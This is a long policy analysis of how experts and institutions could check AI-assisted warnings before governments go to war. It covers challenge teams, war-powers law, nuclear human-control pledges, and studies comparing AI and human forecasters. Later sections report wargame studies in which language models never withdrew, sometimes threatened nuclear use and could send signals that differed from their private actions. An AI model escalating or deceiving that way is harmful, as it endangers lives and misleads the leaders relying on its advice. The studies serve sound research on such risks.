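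Britain already has something similar. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook that encouraged everyone to raise a "reasonable challenge", and in 2022 it set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge. AI could do some of the challenging too. The research agency for American intelligence has a programme called REASON, which is developing software to find overlooked evidence and weak reasoning in analysts' reports. Such software would be quick, but it might miss the same things as the warning system if both had learned from the same data.

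Challengers can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 the American government brought in outside experts, known as Team B, to review the CIA's assessment of Soviet military power. Team B thought the CIA had been too complacent, and the agency revised its estimates. Many of Team B's claims about Soviet weapons turned out to be exaggerated. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Pentagon office supplied its own intelligence on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Douglas Feith, the official responsible, defended this as healthy criticism of the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating the evidence.

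A government that wants a war can use a challenge team to attack the analysts who doubt the need for one. One safeguard would be to make the team challenge reassuring and alarming assessments equally, and to circulate its record within the government so that officials could see whether its objections always favoured the same conclusion.

The team's place in the organisation also matters. Nobody reads its work if it is too far from the leader, but members who work too closely with the office they criticise may start to think like their colleagues or worry about their next promotion. Erskine and Davis write in Erskine's report that an organisation can build deference into its procedures by reducing the time it allows for checks. For example, a team could remain on the organisation chart while its time to challenge a warning is cut from two hours to ten minutes.

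*How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, by Küsters and Conradie, describes a similar problem in military targeting, where a human is formally in the loop but incentives and political pressure undermine their oversight. The same could happen to any of these designs.

### A minimum standard for governing AI

Osonde Osoba, a researcher who has worked at the RAND Corporation, proposes a minimal standard for governing military AI, adapted from the private sector. Companies with AI governance programmes usually keep a list of their AI systems, name someone responsible for each, assess risks before use and record failures. Osoba wants to build a culture of accountability among people who combine technical knowledge with good judgement. He argues in Erskine's report that even a simple programme may help with this, and that technical explanations of how a model works will not settle who is accountable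 for using it.

Other contributors to the report suggest rules that would fit into such a standard. Deeks wants contracts that let a defence department see a supplier's data, training process and known limitations. Assaad and Williams want governments to write down what the system does, what people do, and which changes to the system require a new risk assessment.

That last rule could matter a lot in a crisis. Suppose a supplier updates a warning model on Tuesday and the model predicts an attack on Thursday. Under a sensible standard, the person responsible would already know whether the department may use the updated version before testing it or must return to the old one. Without one, officials would argue about this while the prime minister waited.

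The standard gives power to whoever signs off a system before a crisis, but it does not entitle experts to be heard during one. It may also become a formality if officials complete the risk assessment after the government has already decided to use the system. Osoba recommends regular exercises to look for blind spots and warns that inefficient governance could weaken deterrence by slowing a state's decisions.

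### Comparing the five designs

The times in the table are rough estimates for a government that has prepared properly.

| Design | Who takes part | Power | Time added in a crisis | Work done beforehand | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior experts at the decision | High-ranking officers, intelligence specialists | Share in the decision | One to several hours; less if they are on call | Choosing and training experts, rehearsing | They see only what reaches them, or the leader meets elsewhere |
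| AI oversight body | Experts in law, ethics and technology, civil society, developers, integrators, decision makers | Advise | Hours to days if the full body meets; almost none if it has already given its advice | Reviewing systems, recording who answers for each | Leaders ignore it or hide behind it |
| Integrators | Engineers, project managers, lawyers, interface specialists | Build checks into the system, shut it down | Minutes for each built-in check | Nearly all of it | Powerful users overrule them or avoid the system |
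| Challenge function | Officials or outsiders separate from the analysts | Dispute the warning | Half an hour to several hours | Collecting false alarms and alternative explanations, red teaming | Nobody reads its work, or leaders use it to promote a war |
| Governance standard | Everyone who buys, runs or uses the system | Set conditions for use | None if the approvals are complete; possibly days if they are not | Nearly all of it | It becomes paperwork |

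The designs that add the least time are mostly carried out before anyone knows what the crisis will be. An integrator can make sure that software does not count the same report twice, but cannot know in advance why a general has moved a brigade. Senior experts can find out, but doing so takes some of the time the government has left. A state could adopt all five designs, and the earlier ones would save the experts time by removing errors that can be corrected without knowledge of the adversary.

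### One warning through two designs

Imagine that at 18:00 on a Monday a government's AI system estimates a 76 per cent probability that a rival navy will land troops on a disputed island within 36 hours. It bases this on four signs: landing ships are loading, the port has ordered extra fuel, ferry companies have cancelled services and military radio traffic has increased. Its top-ranked option is to bomb the ships before they leave port.

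**With a challenge function**, a challenge team receives the warning at the same time as the analysts. By 18:40 it has found that the reports of fuel orders and cancelled ferries both come from one news agency story, which several websites had copied. The system had treated them as independent signs. Correcting this lowers the estimate to 58 per cent. The team also has a record of the system's eleven earlier warnings about this port, none of which was followed by a landing.

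At 19:30 the team finishes a one-page challenge. The team suggests that the rival may be preparing an exercise or a show of force before next week's trade talks, and asks for a reconnaissance flight to check whether the ships are carrying troops. The prime minister reads the page at 19:45. The defence minister replies that 58 per cent is still far too high to wait. Nobody from the team is in the room to answer, and the prime minister could order the strike.

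**With senior experts at the decision.** The warning passes through the analysts and reaches the prime minister's meeting at 19:00, still at 76 per cent. An admiral says that ships load in much the same way for an exercise, and that bombing them in port would certainly start the fighting the government hopes to avoid. An intelligence specialist who has followed the rival's navy for years asks where its marine brigade is, because no landing would happen without it. It takes 50 minutes to find out that most of the brigade is in barracks 600 kilometres away.

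The experts refuse to accept the warning as grounds for a strike. At 21:15 they and the prime minister agree to send a reconnaissance aircraft and two warships towards the island. The warships cause more radio traffic on the other side, and nobody has noticed the duplicated news story in the data. As a result, the system produces a new estimate of 81 per cent around midnight, and the experts have to start again.

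In this example, the challenge team finds the error in the data but has no influence over the decision, while the experts make a better decision despite having a worse estimate. If the challenge team and the experts had both been in place, the one-page challenge would have reached the experts half an hour into their meeting, and an integrator could have removed the duplicate before midnight. The challenge team would need the right to send its page straight to the meeting without permission from the office whose warning it criticises.

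## Experts, elected leaders and the law

In the invented crisis over the island, the experts refused to accept the warning and the prime minister went along with them. A prime minister who disagreed could have overruled them and bombed the port. Many people would say the prime minister should have that power, because voters elected the prime minister, not the admiral.

### The democratic objection

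The people who live with the consequences of a decision about war should be able to punish whoever made it. They can vote out a government, but they have no way to punish a retired intelligence specialist whose veto stopped the country from defending an island it then lost.

Expertise is also of limited use on moral questions. An admiral can estimate how many sailors would die to keep the island, but experience gives the admiral no special standing to say whether the island is worth their lives. Democracies leave that question to people who must defend their answer in public.

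Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University, who contributed to Erskine's report, argues that efforts to make the technology transparent should not come at the expense of social and political openness. A government could publish every detail of its warning model without telling the public why it went to war.

These are good reasons for denying experts the final say but weaker reasons for leaving them out, because AI already gives influence to people nobody elected, such as the integrators who set up a minister's screen. Erskine and Miller describe research by Miah Hammond-Errey, who argues that AI infrastructure concentrates power in American technology companies, which could undermine the autonomy of states that rely on it for decisions about war. A leader who uses such a system without experts avoids sharing power with them, but has no one to help question the output of a supplier's software.

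Democracies let unelected officials overrule ministers in some fields. A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market even if the health minister wants it. People accept this because the legislature has given the regulator a narrow question, whether the medicine is safe and works, and can change the rules later. The decision to go to war is far too broad to delegate this way, but judging whether intelligence shows that an attack is coming is much closer to what a regulator does.

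### Who decides in the United States

The American Constitution divides the power to go to war between Congress, which declares war, and the president, who commands the armed forces. Congress last declared war in June 1942. Since then it has sometimes authorised force short of declaring war, as it did in 2002 before the invasion of Iraq, and presidents have often used force without its authorisation.

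The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Presidents must end the operation after 60 days unless Congress approves it, with up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. The bombing of Libya in 2011 passed the 60-day limit without approval. The Pentagon's top lawyer and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thought the limit applied. President Barack Obama sided with the White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser, who thought the operation did not amount to "hostilities". All four were experts, so guaranteeing an expert a place in the decision may do little to restrain a president who can choose which one to believe.

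American law already guarantees some experts a hearing. Congress made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the president's principal military adviser, but kept the chairman out of the chain of command, which runs from the president through the defence secretary to the commanders of the forces. If another member of the Joint Chiefs submits a dissenting opinion, the chairman must present it with the chairman's own advice. Congress could write a similar rule for AI-assisted warnings, requiring an analyst's written objection to reach the president with the warning.

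People other than the president have even less power over the use of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) reaffirms that the president is the "sole authority" to direct their use. The president may ask advisers for their views but does not need anyone's agreement.

In August 1974, during Richard Nixon's last days in office, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Schlesinger had studied nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, so he was about as expert as a core decision maker could be, and many Americans were probably glad to learn what he had done. But he had no legal power to overrule a president, and the next person to try this might have worse judgement or motives.

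In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that, before a first use of nuclear weapons, the defence secretary should have to certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was lawful. Like the drug regulator, each official would answer a narrow question, and neither would decide whether the attack was wise.

### Who decides in Britain and Australia

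British governments go to war under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch and that ministers now exercise. No law requires a vote in Parliament. After the House of Commons voted on Iraq in March 2003, a convention developed that MPs should debate military action beforehand. In August 2013 they voted by 285 to 272 against a government motion on strikes in Syria, and the prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the result. But Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in April 2018 without consulting MPs first, and Rishi Sunak did the same in Yemen in January 2024. Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons.

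Australia has no nuclear weapons, but its law also leaves the decision to go to war with the executive. In practice the prime minister decides with the National Security Committee of cabinet, and military and intelligence chiefs attend only to advise. A parliamentary committee that reviewed this arrangement in 2023 recommended keeping it, but wanted ministers to explain their decisions to parliament.

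Giving experts more power would therefore mean different things in each country.

| Decision | A vote for experts | A veto over the war | A veto over AI-assisted evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, conventional war | The president could ignore it, because the National Security Council only advises | Courts might reject a law that bound the commander in chief this way, and the president could dismiss the expert | Congress could probably require it for intelligence reports; the president could act on other grounds |
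| United States, nuclear weapons | No effect while the president has sole authority | Would end sole authority | Would improve the warning, but the president could still order a launch |
| United Kingdom | A prime minister could allow it in a cabinet committee, and a successor could withdraw it | Would need an Act of Parliament to last, and ministers would answer for a decision they did not control | A rule for the intelligence agencies would be enough, though ministers could change it |
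| Australia | Ministers could give officials a vote in the National Security Committee, and take it away | Much as in Britain | Much as in Britain, but experts might need access to allies' original intelligence |

### A place in the room without the final say

A government could answer the democratic objection by requiring experts to take part while leaving the decision to elected leaders. Whether the experts would still be "core decision makers", as Davis wants, depends on what happens when they disagree with the leaders.

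In January 2003 Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's senior lawyer, advised that invading Iraq without a further Security Council resolution would be unlawful. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, replied that he noted the advice but did not accept it, and Wood's disagreement had no effect on the decision. The public learned of the exchange seven years later, through the official inquiry into the war.

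Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the armed forces, was in a stronger position because the government needed him to carry out the invasion. He asked for a clear assurance that it would be lawful. On 7 March the attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, had written a long opinion in which he said a second resolution was the safest legal course, but accepted that the government could make a reasonable case without one. Within days, Goldsmith said clearly that the invasion would be lawful.

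Boyce's request made the government answer an important question. But it required a yes or no, and the cabinet never saw the doubts in the longer opinion. If an expert has to approve or reject a 76 per cent warning, the expert's answer could hide the uncertainty in the same way.

British civil servants have a better tool for disagreement, although its purpose is to control public spending. If a department's most senior official thinks a minister's plan is improper, unworkable or poor value, the official asks for a written direction. The minister can then sign it and go ahead, taking responsibility for the decision. The national auditor receives a copy, and the government normally publishes it.

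A similar rule could apply to AI-assisted warnings. An expert who could not accept a warning would write a paragraph giving their reasons and saying how uncertain they were. The prime minister could still rely on the warning, but only by signing a direction, and a parliamentary committee that handles secret intelligence would receive both documents. This would take minutes and would stop a leader from claiming afterwards that the experts had agreed.

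The papers would be useful even if nobody outside the government saw them for years. Sarah Logan, whose research Erskine and Miller also describe, observes that officials produce records when they consider going to war, which people can later use to hold leaders to account. She is concerned about what happens to accountability when AI disrupts this documented process. A signed direction would at least record what the leader knew about the weakness of the evidence.

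Under such a rule, experts would be core decision makers on the evidence but would only advise on whether to go to war. This is a smaller role than Davis's phrase suggests, but probably as large a role as a democracy should give them. The rule's effect would still depend on how governments choose the experts, because a prime minister could avoid ever having to sign anything by appointing only agreeable people.

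### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

Governments' public promises about AI and the resort to force are simpler than this, and nearly all concern nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made an early joint promise of "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. It appears in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022 for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

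The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings a leader receives. The governments also said they would continue to set procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. That time could improve a leader's judgement more than the presence of a human would, though the paper does not specify how much time is sufficient.

In its nuclear strategy report of November 2024, the United States used almost the same wording, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The public report summarises classified guidance that President Joe Biden reportedly issued in April 2024, according to Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*. The commitment is a matter of policy, so a later president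 can replace it.

In December 2024, Congress wrote a narrower version of the principle into law in its annual defence act. The act makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy covers how the order is carried out, but not the information the decision is based on. A stronger bill from 2023 would have denied federal money for launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it before its term ended in January 2025.

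Biden and President Xi Jinping of China also made a promise in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The promise was a diplomatic achievement between rivals, but it was narrow, since a leader could keep it and still approve a launch because of a false AI warning.

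A year later, the UN General Assembly tried to go further by adopting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. In it, states demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear forces and carry their communications, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that by themselves start a decision to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command.

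The UN resolution, which is not legally binding, received 118 votes in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. France and Britain voted against a text that approvingly quoted their own promise of human control. They were apparently willing to commit to it themselves, but not to have other states demand it of them.

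### Which human?

These promises do not specify what the human in the loop has to know, so a junior officer who glances at a warning could satisfy them as well as a specialist who checks it carefully. The American report names the president as the person who decides but does not describe the people who handle the warning beforehand.

Erskine and Miller write that the choice of which humans are in the loop seems obviously to matter in the era of Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump. Yet none of the texts requires an expert to check an AI-assisted warning before it reaches the leader.

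A nuclear-armed state's promise may also fail to cover the allies that supply its intelligence. Benjamin Zala, a specialist in nuclear politics who contributed to Erskine's report, wants governments to assess the risks of AI in early warning, including when non-nuclear allies use it. If Australian software mistook a missile test for an attack and Australia passed the warning to the United States, an American officer could examine it carefully without learning that software had produced it. Zala recommends limiting what governments use AI-assisted warning data for, which would protect them even when they couldn't trace a mistake.

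### Wars that start without nuclear weapons

Governments have promised far less about other wars. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) found no global agreement regulating military AI, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. Most do not address the decision to go to war.

The Blueprint for Action, which 61 states supported after a summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, comes closer. Erskine and Miller point out that it mentions the UN Charter and the risks of miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. But the Blueprint is voluntary, and it explicitly calls for human control only over nuclear weapons.

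In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. The shorter version of Erskine's report, including Davis's recommendation, was one of the responses. The Secretary-General published a summary in June 2025. The process gave the subject some diplomatic attention, but it does not restrict what states may do.

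The broadest promise so far came from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Two months earlier the countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

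Taken literally, the understanding covers the start of a conventional war. But this is Bessent's account of a conversation, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Boarding a single Chinese ship might not count as a "major" operation, although it could have led to one. Trump's order to attack Iran would have met the requirement without any expert involvement, because a human gave it.

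### Why the gap exists

Erskine and Miller give several reasons for the neglect of decisions to go to war. The simplest is that diplomats concentrate on weapons. A US-led 2023 declaration on military AI, which 51 countries signed, deals with weapons systems and the law on how states fight.

States find it hard to agree even on rules for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for action. But UN talks in November 2026 produced only a weak agreement after opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Diplomats who are struggling to regulate drones that pick their own targets have little reason to start on software that informs a cabinet's decision to go to war.

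Decision-support software also looks harmless because it kills nobody directly. The same language model might summarise a trade dispute and compare military options, so a state could not ban the product without losing its ordinary uses. Rules could instead limit its use in decisions about war, but governments make those decisions in secret. A foreign inspector would find it easier to count missiles than to find out who was in a cabinet meeting and whether they understood any warning they were given. States also dislike outside limits on how they make decisions, especially about war.

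The last reason Erskine and Miller give is a failure of imagination. Regulators can easily overlook a use of AI that has so far only been predicted. The reported near-boarding of the Chinese ship makes the danger easier to imagine.

Their account also helps explain why nuclear weapons are different. Hardly any government wants to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, so governments give up little by promising not to. A promise to have qualified experts check every AI-assisted warning before a conventional war would slow down work that intelligence agencies already do, and rivals could not verify that a state was keeping the promise. But a state could adopt this check without a treaty, since avoiding a war based on a false warning would benefit it even if its rivals did not do the same.

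## Whether experts judge questions of war better than machines

Requiring experts to check AI-assisted warnings is useful only if the experts judge them well. Psychologists have tested experts' political forecasts since the 1980s, and the results cast doubt on Davis's assumption that people who know a subject deeply are better at interpreting events and foreseeing their consequences.

### Keeping score of experts

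During the Cold War, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). The analysts could not all be right, so Tetlock began scoring experts' forecasts. Over nearly two decades, 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics gave him about 28,000 forecasts. He published the results in 2005.

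Most of Tetlock's questions had three possible answers. For instance, a country's defence spending might rise, fall or stay about the same. The expert gave each outcome a probability, and Tetlock then measured calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

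On average, the experts were no more accurate than someone who gave all three outcomes equal odds, and simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat them. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened. They were hardly more accurate inside their own field than outside it, so a Soviet specialist had little advantage over a well-read Latin America specialist on questions about Moscow.

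The more accurate experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, drew on many ideas, doubted themselves and changed their minds. His hedgehogs, who explained everything through one big theory, did worse, especially on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. Unfortunately, hedgehogs make more impressive advisers, because a leader in a crisis would rather hear one confident explanation than several doubtful ones.

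In 2010 the research agency for American intelligence launched a forecasting tournament to find better methods. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with a team of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. It involved over 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026).

The tournament used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an invasion an 80 per cent chance would score (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happened and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it didn't. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

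The Good Judgment Project won the forecasting tournament. The most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, mostly stayed ahead in later years, although few were specialists in the subjects they forecast. They revised their estimates often, usually by small amounts, and were more accurate in teams. In 2013 the journalist David Ignatius reported that they were about 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. Part of that gap may have arisen because the project gave more weight to people with good records when it combined forecasts.

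Subject specialists can forecast as well as superforecasters, whose main qualification is a record of good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people from the two groups who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups performed about equally well, so the specialists' knowledge of their subjects gave them no lead.

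### AI catches up with the best forecasters

Until late 2025 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. ForecastBench scores AI systems and superforecasters on events that have not yet happened. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

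The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

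*Not So Fast* is a reply from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The superforecasters had last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. ForecastBench's questions about football goals and July temperatures are also unlike those decision makers bring to the company. And AI systems may partly be copying the crowd, since an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

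The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving the same new questions to AI systems and to its "Pros", forecasters with excellent records. The table shows results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A lead of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Pros' average lead over the best AI systems, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
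|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94 per cent of the time. Even so, four of the ten Pros beat every individual AI system that summer.

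Some earlier claims that AI could match expert forecasters, such as the one in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), were weaker because they relied on tests about events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research up to May, warns that in such tests a model may have learned the answer from its training data or found it in a search. The 2026 comparisons used questions whose answers nobody knew yet.

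In August 2025, Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, thought language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. Within a year, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he described them as close. He thinks people often use intuition because they lack time for a full analysis, whereas an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

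A government should therefore expect a good AI forecasting system to match the best human forecasters on ordinary geopolitical questions. Most generals and intelligence chiefs have never had their forecasts scored for accuracy, and Tetlock's results give little reason to expect them to do better than the superforecasters. The case for experts has become very weak if it rests on their predicting events more accurately than a machine.

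### What a forecasting score leaves out

Good scores on hundreds of ordinary questions are weak evidence of skill at forecasting events as rare as war. Suppose again that five out of 1,000 tense situations lead to an attack. A forecaster who gives every situation a 0.5 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.005, which is nearly perfect, but the forecasts are useless because they are all the same. A second forecaster gives the five real attacks a 50 per cent chance and everything else 1 per cent. These forecasts would be extremely useful as warnings, but they improve the score by less than 0.004. A government would have to examine the forecasts for the dangerous cases separately, and it would have few to examine.

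In a crisis, forecasters must also change their estimates as news arrives. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models revised their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently. People can do this well. Good Judgment cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when markets swung towards expecting American interest rates to stop rising. The superforecasters barely changed their estimates, because the central bank had given no sign of stopping, and they were right. In a border crisis, a forecaster who follows everyone else's alarm would be a dangerous adviser.

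Governments deciding on war also need answers to conditional questions, such as how the enemy will respond if attacked. Alexander (2026) accepts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. But he reports that it did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The institute's researchers think AI has since improved but still trails the best superforecasters.

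The hardest questions are about causes. Governments usually strike first when they already expect a war, so a high rate of war after first strikes would not prove that the strikes caused it. Researchers cannot rerun history without the strike, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where they can reload an old game, change one decision and see what follows. These experiments may show whether AI can tell causes from coincidences, although the game's rules are much simpler than the world's.

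Both humans and AI also struggle to forecast events that have no precedent. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, but AI did solve one. A war between two states that both rely heavily on AI would also be unprecedented.

### Experts and language models in simulated crises

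Wargames, unlike forecasting tournaments, test what people choose to do in a crisis. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where small Chinese militia vessels had gathered around an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The team first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired, killing or injuring Chinese militia members, and the team had to plan what to do next.

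The researchers asked three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to simulate whole teams playing the same game. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The two newer models were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically, but all three were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the simulated team members hardly argued.

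All three models are now long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues also designed the game to have no best action, so a model that differed from the experts was not necessarily wrong, and the game could not show whether the people or the models had chosen well.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies several details of a story independently to measure how much each one affects the answer. He wrote five scenarios, including a pre-emptive war and the defence of a partner country, and varied seven details with two settings each, producing 640 versions. He gave each version to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, 100 times and asked whether it would order an invasion, on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely).

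The average answer was 35. Strong support at home raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly five to ten points. Civilian deaths mattered least, partly because of the settings Chupilkin used. He compared at least 10,000 military deaths with at most 1,000, but the low setting for civilian deaths was already as high as 5,000. He also didn't vary whether the war would be legal.

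In Chupilkin's comparison of models, GPT-4o gave an average answer of 2, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave 39. A government's choice of supplier could therefore change the advice it gets more than any fact about the war that he varied.

Two studies from 2026 used more recent models, though companies have since released newer ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

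No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Deadlines also changed the results. Claude won all its games against the other models without a time limit but only a third with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three-quarters. A defence ministry that tested a model without a deadline could be badly misled about how it would behave with one.

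Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show that experts would have been more willing to compromise. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have made concessions less attractive than they are to real governments. The fictional setting may matter too, because *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models forecast less accurately when researchers presented a question as part of a story, even when the models had the same news articles.

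In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to make a single choice rather than play a whole game. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and the researchers named real countries as the decision makers. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

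The models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed. A president who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a different one. Human advisers are inconsistent too, and Jensen and colleagues did not test any. But a staff officer can easily ask a model the same question 50 times and show the president how the answers varied.

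These simulations are good reason to distrust a single recommendation from a language model. They are much weaker evidence for trusting experts instead, because three of the four had no human players, and the players in the fourth knew that nobody would die.

### Iraq in 2003

The Iraq war was a harder test of expert judgment, and experts who had examined the evidence for years got the answer wrong. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of the agencies judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of such weapons and no active nuclear programme.

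Much of this was the experts' own error. Claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, so American analysts could not question him properly. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. Analysts also treated the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, thought that the analysts made many reasonable inferences but were far too certain.

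The people with the deepest knowledge sometimes did better. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets. But their dissent did not change the main conclusion that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, which their own department still accepted for other reasons.

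Political pressure is harder to measure. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraqi weapons. It found no evidence that pressure had made analysts change those judgements, but accepted that the atmosphere discouraged doubt. Paul Pillar, formerly the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, thought the pressure was real but subtle, because analysts knew which conclusions the government would welcome. Pressure from Washington cannot easily explain why some intelligence services whose governments opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons.

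Politics clearly mattered more in how officials used other intelligence. CIA analysts doubted that Iraq was working closely with al-Qaeda, yet senior officials kept suggesting that it was. In January 2003 intelligence officers warned that rebuilding Iraq would be long and difficult and that its communities might fight each other. The invasion went ahead two months later, and both warnings proved correct.

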